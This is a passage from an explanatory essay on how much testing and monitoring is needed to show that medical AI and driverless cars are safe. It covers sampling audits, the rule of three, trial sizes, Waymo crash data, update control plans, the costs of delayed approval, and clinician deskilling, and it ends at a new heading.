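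Sepsis is easier to study because it usually appears within hours or days, but the records still have gaps. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having a suspected infection only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model failed to flag an infection that doctors also missed, the study would count the patient as free of sepsis and the model's prediction as correct. The researchers also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because these patients became ill within the first hour, before they had a blood count that Epic considers necessary for reliable scores.

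Experts can fill some of these gaps by rechecking a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. In the earlier example, with a million uses a year and an error rate that rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, they might recheck 10,000 cases a year. They would find about 200 errors before the increase and 250 after it. If the hospitals investigated whenever the experts found at least 230, they would catch the increase about 90% of the time and have a false alarm in about one year in 50. These figures assume that the experts recognise every error and that the hospitals measured the original rate well. At five minutes per case, the work would take about 830 hours, roughly half a working year for one person.

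With a smaller sample of 2,000 cases and a similar rate of false alarms, the experts would catch the decline only about a third of the time. Small hospitals would therefore do better to pool their cases than to run separate checks, although pooling could hide a problem that affects only one hospital.

Random review works well here because errors are fairly common. Suppose the software also made a much more dangerous error once in every 10,000 uses. That error would occur about 100 times a year, but the experts' sample would include only one case on average, and none in more than a third of years. The experts could look harder at the riskiest cases, such as patients who return to hospital soon after a normal result, but only if they already knew where the dangerous errors were likely to be.

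## How much testing can rule out rare failures?

Random checks after release are a poor way to find an error that occurs once in 10,000 uses. A regulator could instead require enough testing before release to rule such errors out, and could calculate the amount needed with simple algebra.

### The rule of three

If a program makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible after such a run is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases without a dangerous error, one can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 3/n.

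Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an error. An error-free record in Nolla's first 500 patients in Utah would rule out only rates above 1 in 167.

A good program can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. The company could run a longer test that tolerates a few errors, but allowing just one would require about 47,000 cases.

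The cases also have to be of the right kind. To show that a program misses fewer than 1 in 100 cases of some aggressive tumour, a company needs 300 patients with that tumour, and the program must detect the tumour in all of them. If one screened woman in 10,000 has it, a screening programme would have to examine 3 million women to find that many patients. Companies can collect known cases from hospital archives instead, but somebody has already found those tumours, so they are probably easier to detect than average.

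### Trials that allow a margin

Most medical trials allow some errors. Many use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the AI is worse than its comparator by more than a set margin. The AI procedure in the mammography trial failed this kind of test on call-backs. The test starts from the assumption that the AI is worse by at least the margin, and the company has to collect enough data to reject that assumption. A trial that is too small will usually fail even if the AI is good, so missing evidence counts against the company. With an ordinary test for a difference, a company could run a tiny trial, find no significant difference and advertise the AI as equal to its comparator.

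If the company expects the AI and the comparator to be equally accurate, the usual formula for the number of cases in each arm of the trial is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the margin. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the regulator accepts a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that is worse by exactly the margin. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if the company wants an 80% chance of passing when the AI is truly as good. With 90% accuracy on both sides, the formula gives these trial sizes:

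| Margin | Cases per arm | Extra errors at the margin, per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 565 | 5,000 |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 14,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1.4 million | 100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases a trial needs, so companies have a strong reason to want a wide margin. But a wide margin moves risk to patients. With a 5-point margin and 565 cases per arm, an AI with an error rate 3 points higher than doctors' would still pass about 18% of the time, and would then make 3,000 extra errors in every 100,000 cases. With a 1-point margin, the company must pay for 28,000 cases in total, and patients wait longer for a good product. Statistics can't determine how to divide these risks, so the regulator should set the margin, or at least approve it, before the trial.

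Strict margins are easier to meet for products that improve care. If the AI's true accuracy is 92% and doctors' is 90%, a trial needs only about 1,430 cases per arm to show that the AI meets a 1-point margin.

Requiring an AI's overall accuracy to be within a set margin of human accuracy provides almost no protection against rare disasters. Suppose doctors make a fatal mistake in 1 case in 10,000. A trial would need about 157,000 patients per arm to rule out the AI doubling that rate.

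### One failure in a billion

Engineers who build aircraft controls have long worked with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

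Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment, programmers reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach a similar standard. Software that reads scans is a little like this, because a computer can run it on thousands of stored images overnight. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, and for scans that can take an expert several minutes.

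Another idea is to have several teams write separate programs and use the answer that most of the programs give. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so even an AI model from another company may not be an independent check.

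Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing can't establish extremely low failure rates. If engineers start with no other evidence and a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, they can give it only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Confidence that it will run safely for a billion hours has to come mostly from something other than testing. In another paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

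Engineers can add other kinds of evidence. They can sometimes prove mathematically that a program follows its specification, which would suit the fixed dosing rules in a product like UpDoc but not tumour detection, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a tumour looks like. Engineers can also limit the damage from an error, as UpDoc's cap on dose changes does. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. However, someone has to judge whether the argument is sound, and a safety case rarely supports a figure as precise as one in a billion.

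Regulators can also let use grow in step with the evidence. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues for limiting risk during such gradual deployment. A rough version uses the rule of three, which says that after n cases without an error, the error rate is probably below 3/n. A next stage of n cases should then produce no more than about three errors on average.

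Most medical AI doesn't need to be nearly this reliable to match people. Radiologists miss cancers far more often than once in a billion scans, and a trial of ordinary size can show whether software misses more. The argument against relying on tests applies mainly to failures that are very rare and catastrophic.

### When 30,000 cases are not 30,000 tests

All these calculations assume that each test case is drawn independently from the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose a company tests its program on 30,000 images, 100 from each of 300 patients. If the program gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the company effectively has only 300 independent cases, and the rule of three excludes only error rates above 1%.

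Errors are usually less closely linked than that. If each patient supplies m images and the correlation between errors on the same patient's images is r, the company should divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1) × r to get the equivalent number of independent images. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 30,000 images to about 2,750.

Images from one hospital or one make of scanner are also alike, and collecting more of them won't show how well the system works on another make. The calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way under test as in use, which is doubtful for some general-purpose models.

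The assumption of independence also fails when every copy of a system shares the same flaws. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The whole fleet runs the same software, so every car may handle an unfamiliar situation equally badly, and millions of safe miles on ordinary roads provide little evidence about whether they will. Confidence intervals that treat crashes as independent are therefore too narrow.

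### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Driving shows these limits best in practice, because crashes are hard to hide and some companies know exactly how far their cars have driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles. Schneier cites the paper in *AI vs. Human Drivers* as an argument that side-by-side comparisons won't be enough.

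Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the shorter distance. But that distance would be enough only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category, and says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher of self-driving safety, puts the distance needed at a billion miles. Waymo (2026) says its cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, so they would need about another three and a half years to reach a billion.

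Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show a reduction in them. Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance on the same kinds of streets. Based on Waymo's published rates, that is three crashes instead of an expected 58 or so. The count is small, but it is still strong evidence of a reduction. If we treat the human rate as known, the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction.

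The results for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in three of them because its cars had no crashes of this kind there. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three.

| City | Miles driven | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected of humans | Highest plausible Waymo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
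| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have serious crashes at less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, the same result is compatible with a rate about 60% higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance there without a serious crash.

### An independent comparison and its critics

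Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, although a peer-reviewed journal published its researchers' earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

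The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, with 64 such crashes. Given chance variation in a count that small, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Injury crashes fell by 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82% over its longer record. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

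The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles on public roads. A stricter or looser judgement would change the result, but probably not enough to remove a gap this large.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that nobody was inside the car in 52% of driverless crashes, which complicates the comparison with human drivers. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Having no passengers to injure is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by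 82%.

Others question which drivers Waymo is compared with. Its benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, but someone deciding whether to replace taxi drivers would want to know how taxi drivers compare. Waymo says no public data exist that would allow this comparison across a wide range of crashes. An organisation called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars had more crashes with a serious injury or death than New York's existing for-hire vehicles, though Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the claim. Waymo's results also exclude freeways, where it suspended its service, and none of the cities they cover has much snow.

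Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, says we don't know. He is right about deaths. But the evidence is now good enough to say that Waymo's cars have done better than the average driver on injuries on city streets in the places where Waymo operates. Nobody can yet say the same of driverless cars in general.

### Crashes without miles

Unlike the device reports in MAUDE, crash reports have a natural denominator, miles driven. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. But IIHS points out that companies don't have to report their mileage and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

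Raw counts can mislead here as much as in medicine. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that recorded autonomous-vehicle incidents rose slightly over time while incidents per mile fell, although chance could explain either trend. The rate is also doubtful because the mileage data came only from California, while the incidents came from several places.

Companies also fill in the crash forms differently. Jang found that searching for driverless crashes by selecting reports with "None" as the driver type yields 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Cruise, a rival, instead listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator.

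A manufacturer may not know about a crash. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that the duty to report starts only when a company receives notice of a crash. Ford learned of a fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system two weeks later, from a social media post.

### Who has to prove that a car is unsafe?

The US government doesn't approve cars before sale. According to NHTSA, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. The rest must not pose an "unreasonable risk to safety", and the agency can investigate when it suspects a vehicle does. The default is close to "allowed until shown harmful", and the regulator has to make the case that a defect exists. In September 2026, the agency began examining how Tesla had certified its Cybercab,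 a taxi designed for driverless use (Gastelu, 2026, *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination*).

Recalls leave many privately owned cars unrepaired. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that makers completed repairs on only 67% of recalled vehicles between 2010 and 2014. But a company that owns its whole fleet can correct the software in every car once it knows about a fault.

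NHTSA now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that he wants makers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Such tests can't show that deaths will be rare, but they can screen out very bad systems with little testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track in Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, a system has a 95% chance of crashing at least once in its first 1,000 miles, so a regulator could detect it within a week.

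Congress is considering a different approach in the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026. The bill would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would create a national database of crashes and mileage, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Mileage reporting would fill the biggest gap in the present data. But Smart Cities Dive reports that an earlier draft let companies certify their own safety cases. Testifying on that draft for the Center for Auto Safety, Brooks (2026) objected that it would allow commercial use without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". If no outsider reviews a safety case, the developer both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

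### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company is right that dividing them by version would weaken the statistics, but passengers ride with only the latest version. At 4 million miles a week, a new release would need under four weeks without a serious crash to show that its serious-crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. It would need about eight months without one to show that its rate was less than twice Waymo's own past rate, and the company might well have replaced it by then. An update could therefore make the cars considerably more dangerous without anyone being able to tell from serious crashes.

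Most updates leave most of a model's answers unchanged, so repeating the whole trial after each one would waste useful knowledge. A regulator could still demand it, since a changed model is, strictly speaking, a new product. Suppose instead that a company runs the old and new versions of its model on the same 100,000 stored scans, and they disagree on 200. Experts need to check only those 200 to compare the two versions. If the new version is wrong and the old one right on 10 of them, the update has introduced an error in one scan in 10,000. A trial with separate groups of patients would need to be enormous to detect a change that small.

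Tests on old records predict real-world performance less well when the system's actions affect what happens next. If a car brakes a second earlier, the driver behind reacts differently, and if a chatbot asks a different question, the patient gives a different answer. In these cases, developers can't just replay old records and have to rely on simulations. Old records also can't reveal errors on types of scan they don't include.

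### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve some updates before a company makes them, through a predetermined change control plan like UpDoc's. In its application, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would count as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release any change that fits the description and passes the tests without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application. Innolitics compares this to the common programming practice of writing tests before code, except that here the regulator approves the tests.

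Such a plan keeps the burden of proof on the company and avoids months of delay for routine improvements. Its weakness is that the company runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed, usually before anyone at the FDA sees the results. The company can also keep trying until something passes. If each bad update has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 of them has about a 40% chance of releasing at least one. Reusing the same test cases makes this worse, since developers gradually learn what scores well on them. A good plan would require fresh cases and limit the number of attempts. To prevent bio-creep, it should also compare each update with the original product.

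A plan also applies only when someone decides to make a change. FDA Law Blog notes that a design change triggers new checks under current quality rules, but the performance of generative AI can drift without any distinct change. The company would need to monitor performance regularly to notice the drift.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many companies that build medical products on language models rent the model from another firm. The supplier may update the model to write better code or refuse more harmful requests, without considering the effect on a product that adjusts insulin doses. The device maker may not know exactly what changed, and the supplier usually has no duty to show that the medical product still works. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to handle such changes.

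The simplest protection is for the device maker to stay on one version and have the supplier promise notice of any change, as Innolitics advises. This gives the maker time to repeat its tests. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the maker may have to switch before its tests are finished.

The FDA's paper also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a supplier would describe its model, including its training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications, though each would still have to prove its own product safe. The agency concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical products are probably a small part of a large AI company's business, so few such companies may submit one.

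A regulator has more influence over the device maker. The regulator could authorise the product only with the model version the maker tested, and require a contract that guarantees notice and a minimum period of support. If the supplier changed the model anyway, the maker would have to suspend the affected function until it had repeated the tests. That would be disruptive, particularly if several device makers rented the same model and all had to do this on the same day. But without such a rule, one bad update could reach all their patients at once.

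## What does waiting for proof cost?

A long trial protects patients from a bad product but makes them wait for a good one. Economists have argued since the 1970s that drug regulators give too little weight to the harm from this delay. In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Alex Tabarrok writes that the people a good drug would have saved if it had come sooner lie in an "invisible graveyard". Nobody can name them, so nobody complains to the regulator on their behalf. David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) quotes an FDA commissioner who couldn't find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, though hearings that criticised an approval were too frequent to count.

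### Counting the drugs that never arrived

After thalidomide, Congress began in 1962 to require proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, as Mulligan (2021) recounts in *Peltzman Revisited*.

Fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman used sales to check whether they were. If exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs, sales should have fallen as doctors learned that the drugs didn't work. Sales fell little, so he concluded that few of the drugs had been useless. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year in wasted spending but cost them $350–450 million in lost drugs, information and competition. He compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

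This reasoning works badly for hidden failures. Doctors stop prescribing a useless drug only if they notice it is useless, and a doctor who sees some patients recover and others get worse may never find out. Similarly, steady sales of a program that reads scans would show only that hospitals were satisfied with it.

The pharmacologist William Wardell used medical evidence instead of sales to compare the drugs available in Britain and the US between 1962 and 1971. He concluded that Americans had lost more than they had gained from their stricter rules. The FDA at first denied that it had kept any valuable drug from Americans. But it had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and in 1974 a senior official took back the denial, according to Seidman.

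Peltzman mentioned practolol, a British heart drug, as one of the drugs missing from the US market. British doctors later found that it could seriously damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. In this case, the delay spared Americans a drug whose harm took years to recognise.

Estimates of the lives lost to delays in drug approval vary widely. According to *Quotations*, a collection of economists' judgements about the FDA, Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties relative to foreign regulators. Even the lowest estimate of deaths would be a strong argument for faster approval, but the highest is almost six times as large, and Gieringer urged caution about the data.

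### Setting the pass mark by the severity of the disease

A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by accepting weaker evidence for drugs that treat worse diseases. In a standard trial, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated that the best figure would be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, but 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

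Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version of the paper. They used US data on death and disability to rate the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, where 1 is as bad as death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They rated the harm from taking a useless drug at 0.07 for every disease, based on the average side effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as harmful per patient as approving a useless one. They assumed that each new drug has an even chance of working, and calculated the trial size and pass mark that minimise the expected harm, including harm from delay. The table shows some results from the 2015 version.

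| Disease | Severity | Chance that a useless drug passes | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

A conventional trial would need 1,345 patients per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the same effect. The proposal would therefore make trials shorter for the deadliest diseases but much longer for some others.

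The results depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. If that chance is set at 60% instead of 50% for a new pancreatic cancer drug, a useless drug would have a 51% chance of passing under the model.

The proposal also needs changing before it can apply to AI that replaces a person. A useless cancer drug mostly adds side effects to a disease the patient already has, whereas a bad AI screening program can deprive a woman of the chance of early treatment. A deadlier cancer makes both rejecting a good program and approving a bad one more harmful, so severity alone doesn't justify relaxing the standard. A shortage of radiologists is a better reason, since even a mediocre program may help patients who would otherwise get no screening.

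### When is it better to release first?

The severity model leaves out how long a bad system stays in use, but a simpler rule can include it. Let b be the benefit per year of a good system, h the harm per year of a bad one, T the length of the trial in years, and D the number of years before someone would detect a bad system and stop its use.

Releasing a good system immediately gains bT, the benefit that patients would have missed during the trial. Releasing a bad one causes harm of hD, which a trial would have prevented. If p is the probability that the system is bad, releasing first is better on average when:

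(1 − p) × bT > p × hD

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × hD gives:

p / (1 − p) < bT / (hD)

The left side is the odds that the system is bad. The table shows how high these odds can be before waiting for a two-year trial becomes the better choice.

| Time a bad system stays in use | Highest odds of a bad system, if harm equals benefit | Same odds as a probability | Highest probability if harm is five times the benefit |
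|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 to 1 | 80% | 44% |
| 2 years | 1 to 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 5 years | 2 to 5 | 29% | 7% |
| 10 years | 1 to 5 | 17% | 4% |

If it takes six months to detect and remove a bad system, the rule favours releasing even a system that is probably bad, because two years of possible benefit outweigh six months of possible harm. If it takes ten years, the regulator should be at least 83% sure that the system is good before releasing it.

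The rule accounts for hidden failures through D. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within months, but a program that misses tumours could stay in use for many years because so few such errors are reported to the FDA. D also lasts until people stop using the system, and some hospitals kept using the original Epic sepsis model for at least four years after researchers published its errors. Random checks with a binding stopping rule could reduce D to a month or two for common errors, which might justify releasing a product that would otherwise need a trial first.

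The rule assumes a perfect trial, but real trials sometimes reject good products. Suppose a good program would be useful for ten years, and a two-year trial has a 20% chance of wrongly keeping it off the market for all ten. Patients would then lose an average of 3.6 years of benefit by waiting, instead of two. If a bad program would take ten years to detect, the threshold would rise from 1:5 to about 1:3. A trial can also pass a bad product, in which case patients have waited without gaining any protection.

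The rule also does not account for who gains and who loses. If an AI found ten more cancers in city hospitals and ten fewer in rural ones, there would be no net harm under the rule, but the rural patients would have good reason to object. The rule also treats harm as ending when the system is withdrawn. Some harm is irreversible, so a regulator might reasonably demand better odds than the rule requires when a mistake could kill.

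### Cancer drugs that the FDA approved early

Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases before their makers have fully proved that they help patients. This "accelerated approval" is often based on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, and the maker must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Patients get important drugs about three years sooner this way, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

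The researchers followed 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, some for new uses of the same drug. By August 2024, 102 had been converted to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still awaiting a result. The withdrawals took a median of 3.8 years. With T at 3 years, D at 3.8 and harm equal to benefit, the rule favours early release if the chance of a bad drug is below 44%. Only 23% of the resolved approvals were withdrawn, so the programme looks worthwhile by this measure.

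But a drug can win regular approval without showing that it helps patients live longer or better. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) describes a study of 46 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. The FDA converted 63% of them to regular approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. The programme would fail the test if the other 57% were all bad drugs, but a drug without proof of benefit may still work. Converted drugs can't all be counted as good either, so the evidence doesn't settle whether early release has been worthwhile.

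Early release is safer when the confirmatory trial has already started. Drugs whose trials were under way when they received accelerated approval converted to regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Drugs with weak early results also took longer, so patients may wait longest for proof about the drugs that most need it. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval.

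Follow-up studies of medical devices are often slower still. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* cites an earlier finding that, within three to five years, researchers had completed only 13% of the studies begun after premarket approval. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that, within eight to ten years, companies had completed and published about a third of the studies the FDA required after approval. A company has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale, and the same problem could arise in the TEMPO pilot. Releasing first can therefore make D longer than a regulator expected when it decided.

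### What a large trial of AI found

The case for waiting is stronger when a good trial is practical, as Sweden's MASAI trial was. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. It took over part of the second radiologist's work, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that AI can safely clear patients without one.

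Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. Some are fast-growing tumours that no reader could have seen, but screening missed others, so the trial measured hidden failures directly.

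| Measure | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's non-inferiority margin was a 20% increase, so the AI passed narrowly. It may have reduced interval cancers, but the trial doesn't prove that it did.

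The rise in sensitivity is better evidence of a benefit. Finding harmless tumours can also raise sensitivity, but here it rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which are more likely to be harmless. Overdiagnosis therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

MASAI's main results came nearly five years after the trial enrolled its first participants. Suppose that in 2021 a screening programme expected a good system to prevent 21 interval cancers per 100,000 women, as MASAI's figures suggest, and a bad one to cause an extra 35, about the size of the trial's margin. If the trial took five years and removing a bad system took ten, the rule would favour releasing first when the chance of a bad system was below about 23%. If the programme could remove a bad system within a year, that threshold would be 75%.

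Patients lose less from a trial within a screening programme than the rule assumes, because half of the participants get the AI during the trial. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger British study of this kind, which will test whether software can replace the second reader for 700,000 women at 30 sites.

The benefit may be larger when AI adds care instead of replacing a reader. The ScreenTrustMRI trial studied women who had clear mammograms but whom an AI rated as high risk. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who had an extra MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". Much of that benefit comes from the MRI, but the AI helps choose who gets one.

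### When doctors lose practice

Withdrawing a bad product limits the harm only if people can still work as they did before. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The study covered four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot polyps, then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it.

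The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after this change. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network reports. That is 60 fewer per 1,000 colonoscopies (95% confidence interval: 16 to 105). A comment published with the study called the finding the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025).

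The before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). A few months of data also can't show whether the effect lasts. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected over-reliance on AI (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any ability, and could recover quickly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study as reassuring.

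Even a temporary loss of skill would make a release harder to undo. Suppose a hospital removes a bad system after six months, but its doctors need two years to regain their skills. If their weaker performance during those two years does half as much harm per year as the system did, the total harm equals that of 18 months of the bad system instead of six. In the example with a two-year trial, the highest acceptable odds that the system is bad would fall from 4:1 to 4:3.

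Doctors' loss of skill can also make a bad system look good. Suppose an AI working alone would find adenomas in 25% of patients. It would do worse than the Polish doctors did before they used AI, but better than they did afterwards. A hospital that compared the two only after introducing the AI might keep it for the wrong reason. Hospitals should therefore measure their doctors' performance before introducing the AI and compare the AI with that figure.

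The hospital could also set aside some cases for doctors to handle without AI. That may not be enough, because the Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI and their detection rate fell anyway. The hospital would need to track results in the cases it set aside and retrain doctors whose performance dropped, which would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

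## Can injured people prove that the machine was wrong?

People who favour early release often rely on lawsuits to keep companies careful, since a company may have to pay if its product hurts someone. But the person who sues usually has to prove her case. An injured patient may therefore have to prove that a product was unsafe even though neither its maker nor the regulator had discovered this.

Two scandals involving much simpler software than today's AI show how hard this can be.

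### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

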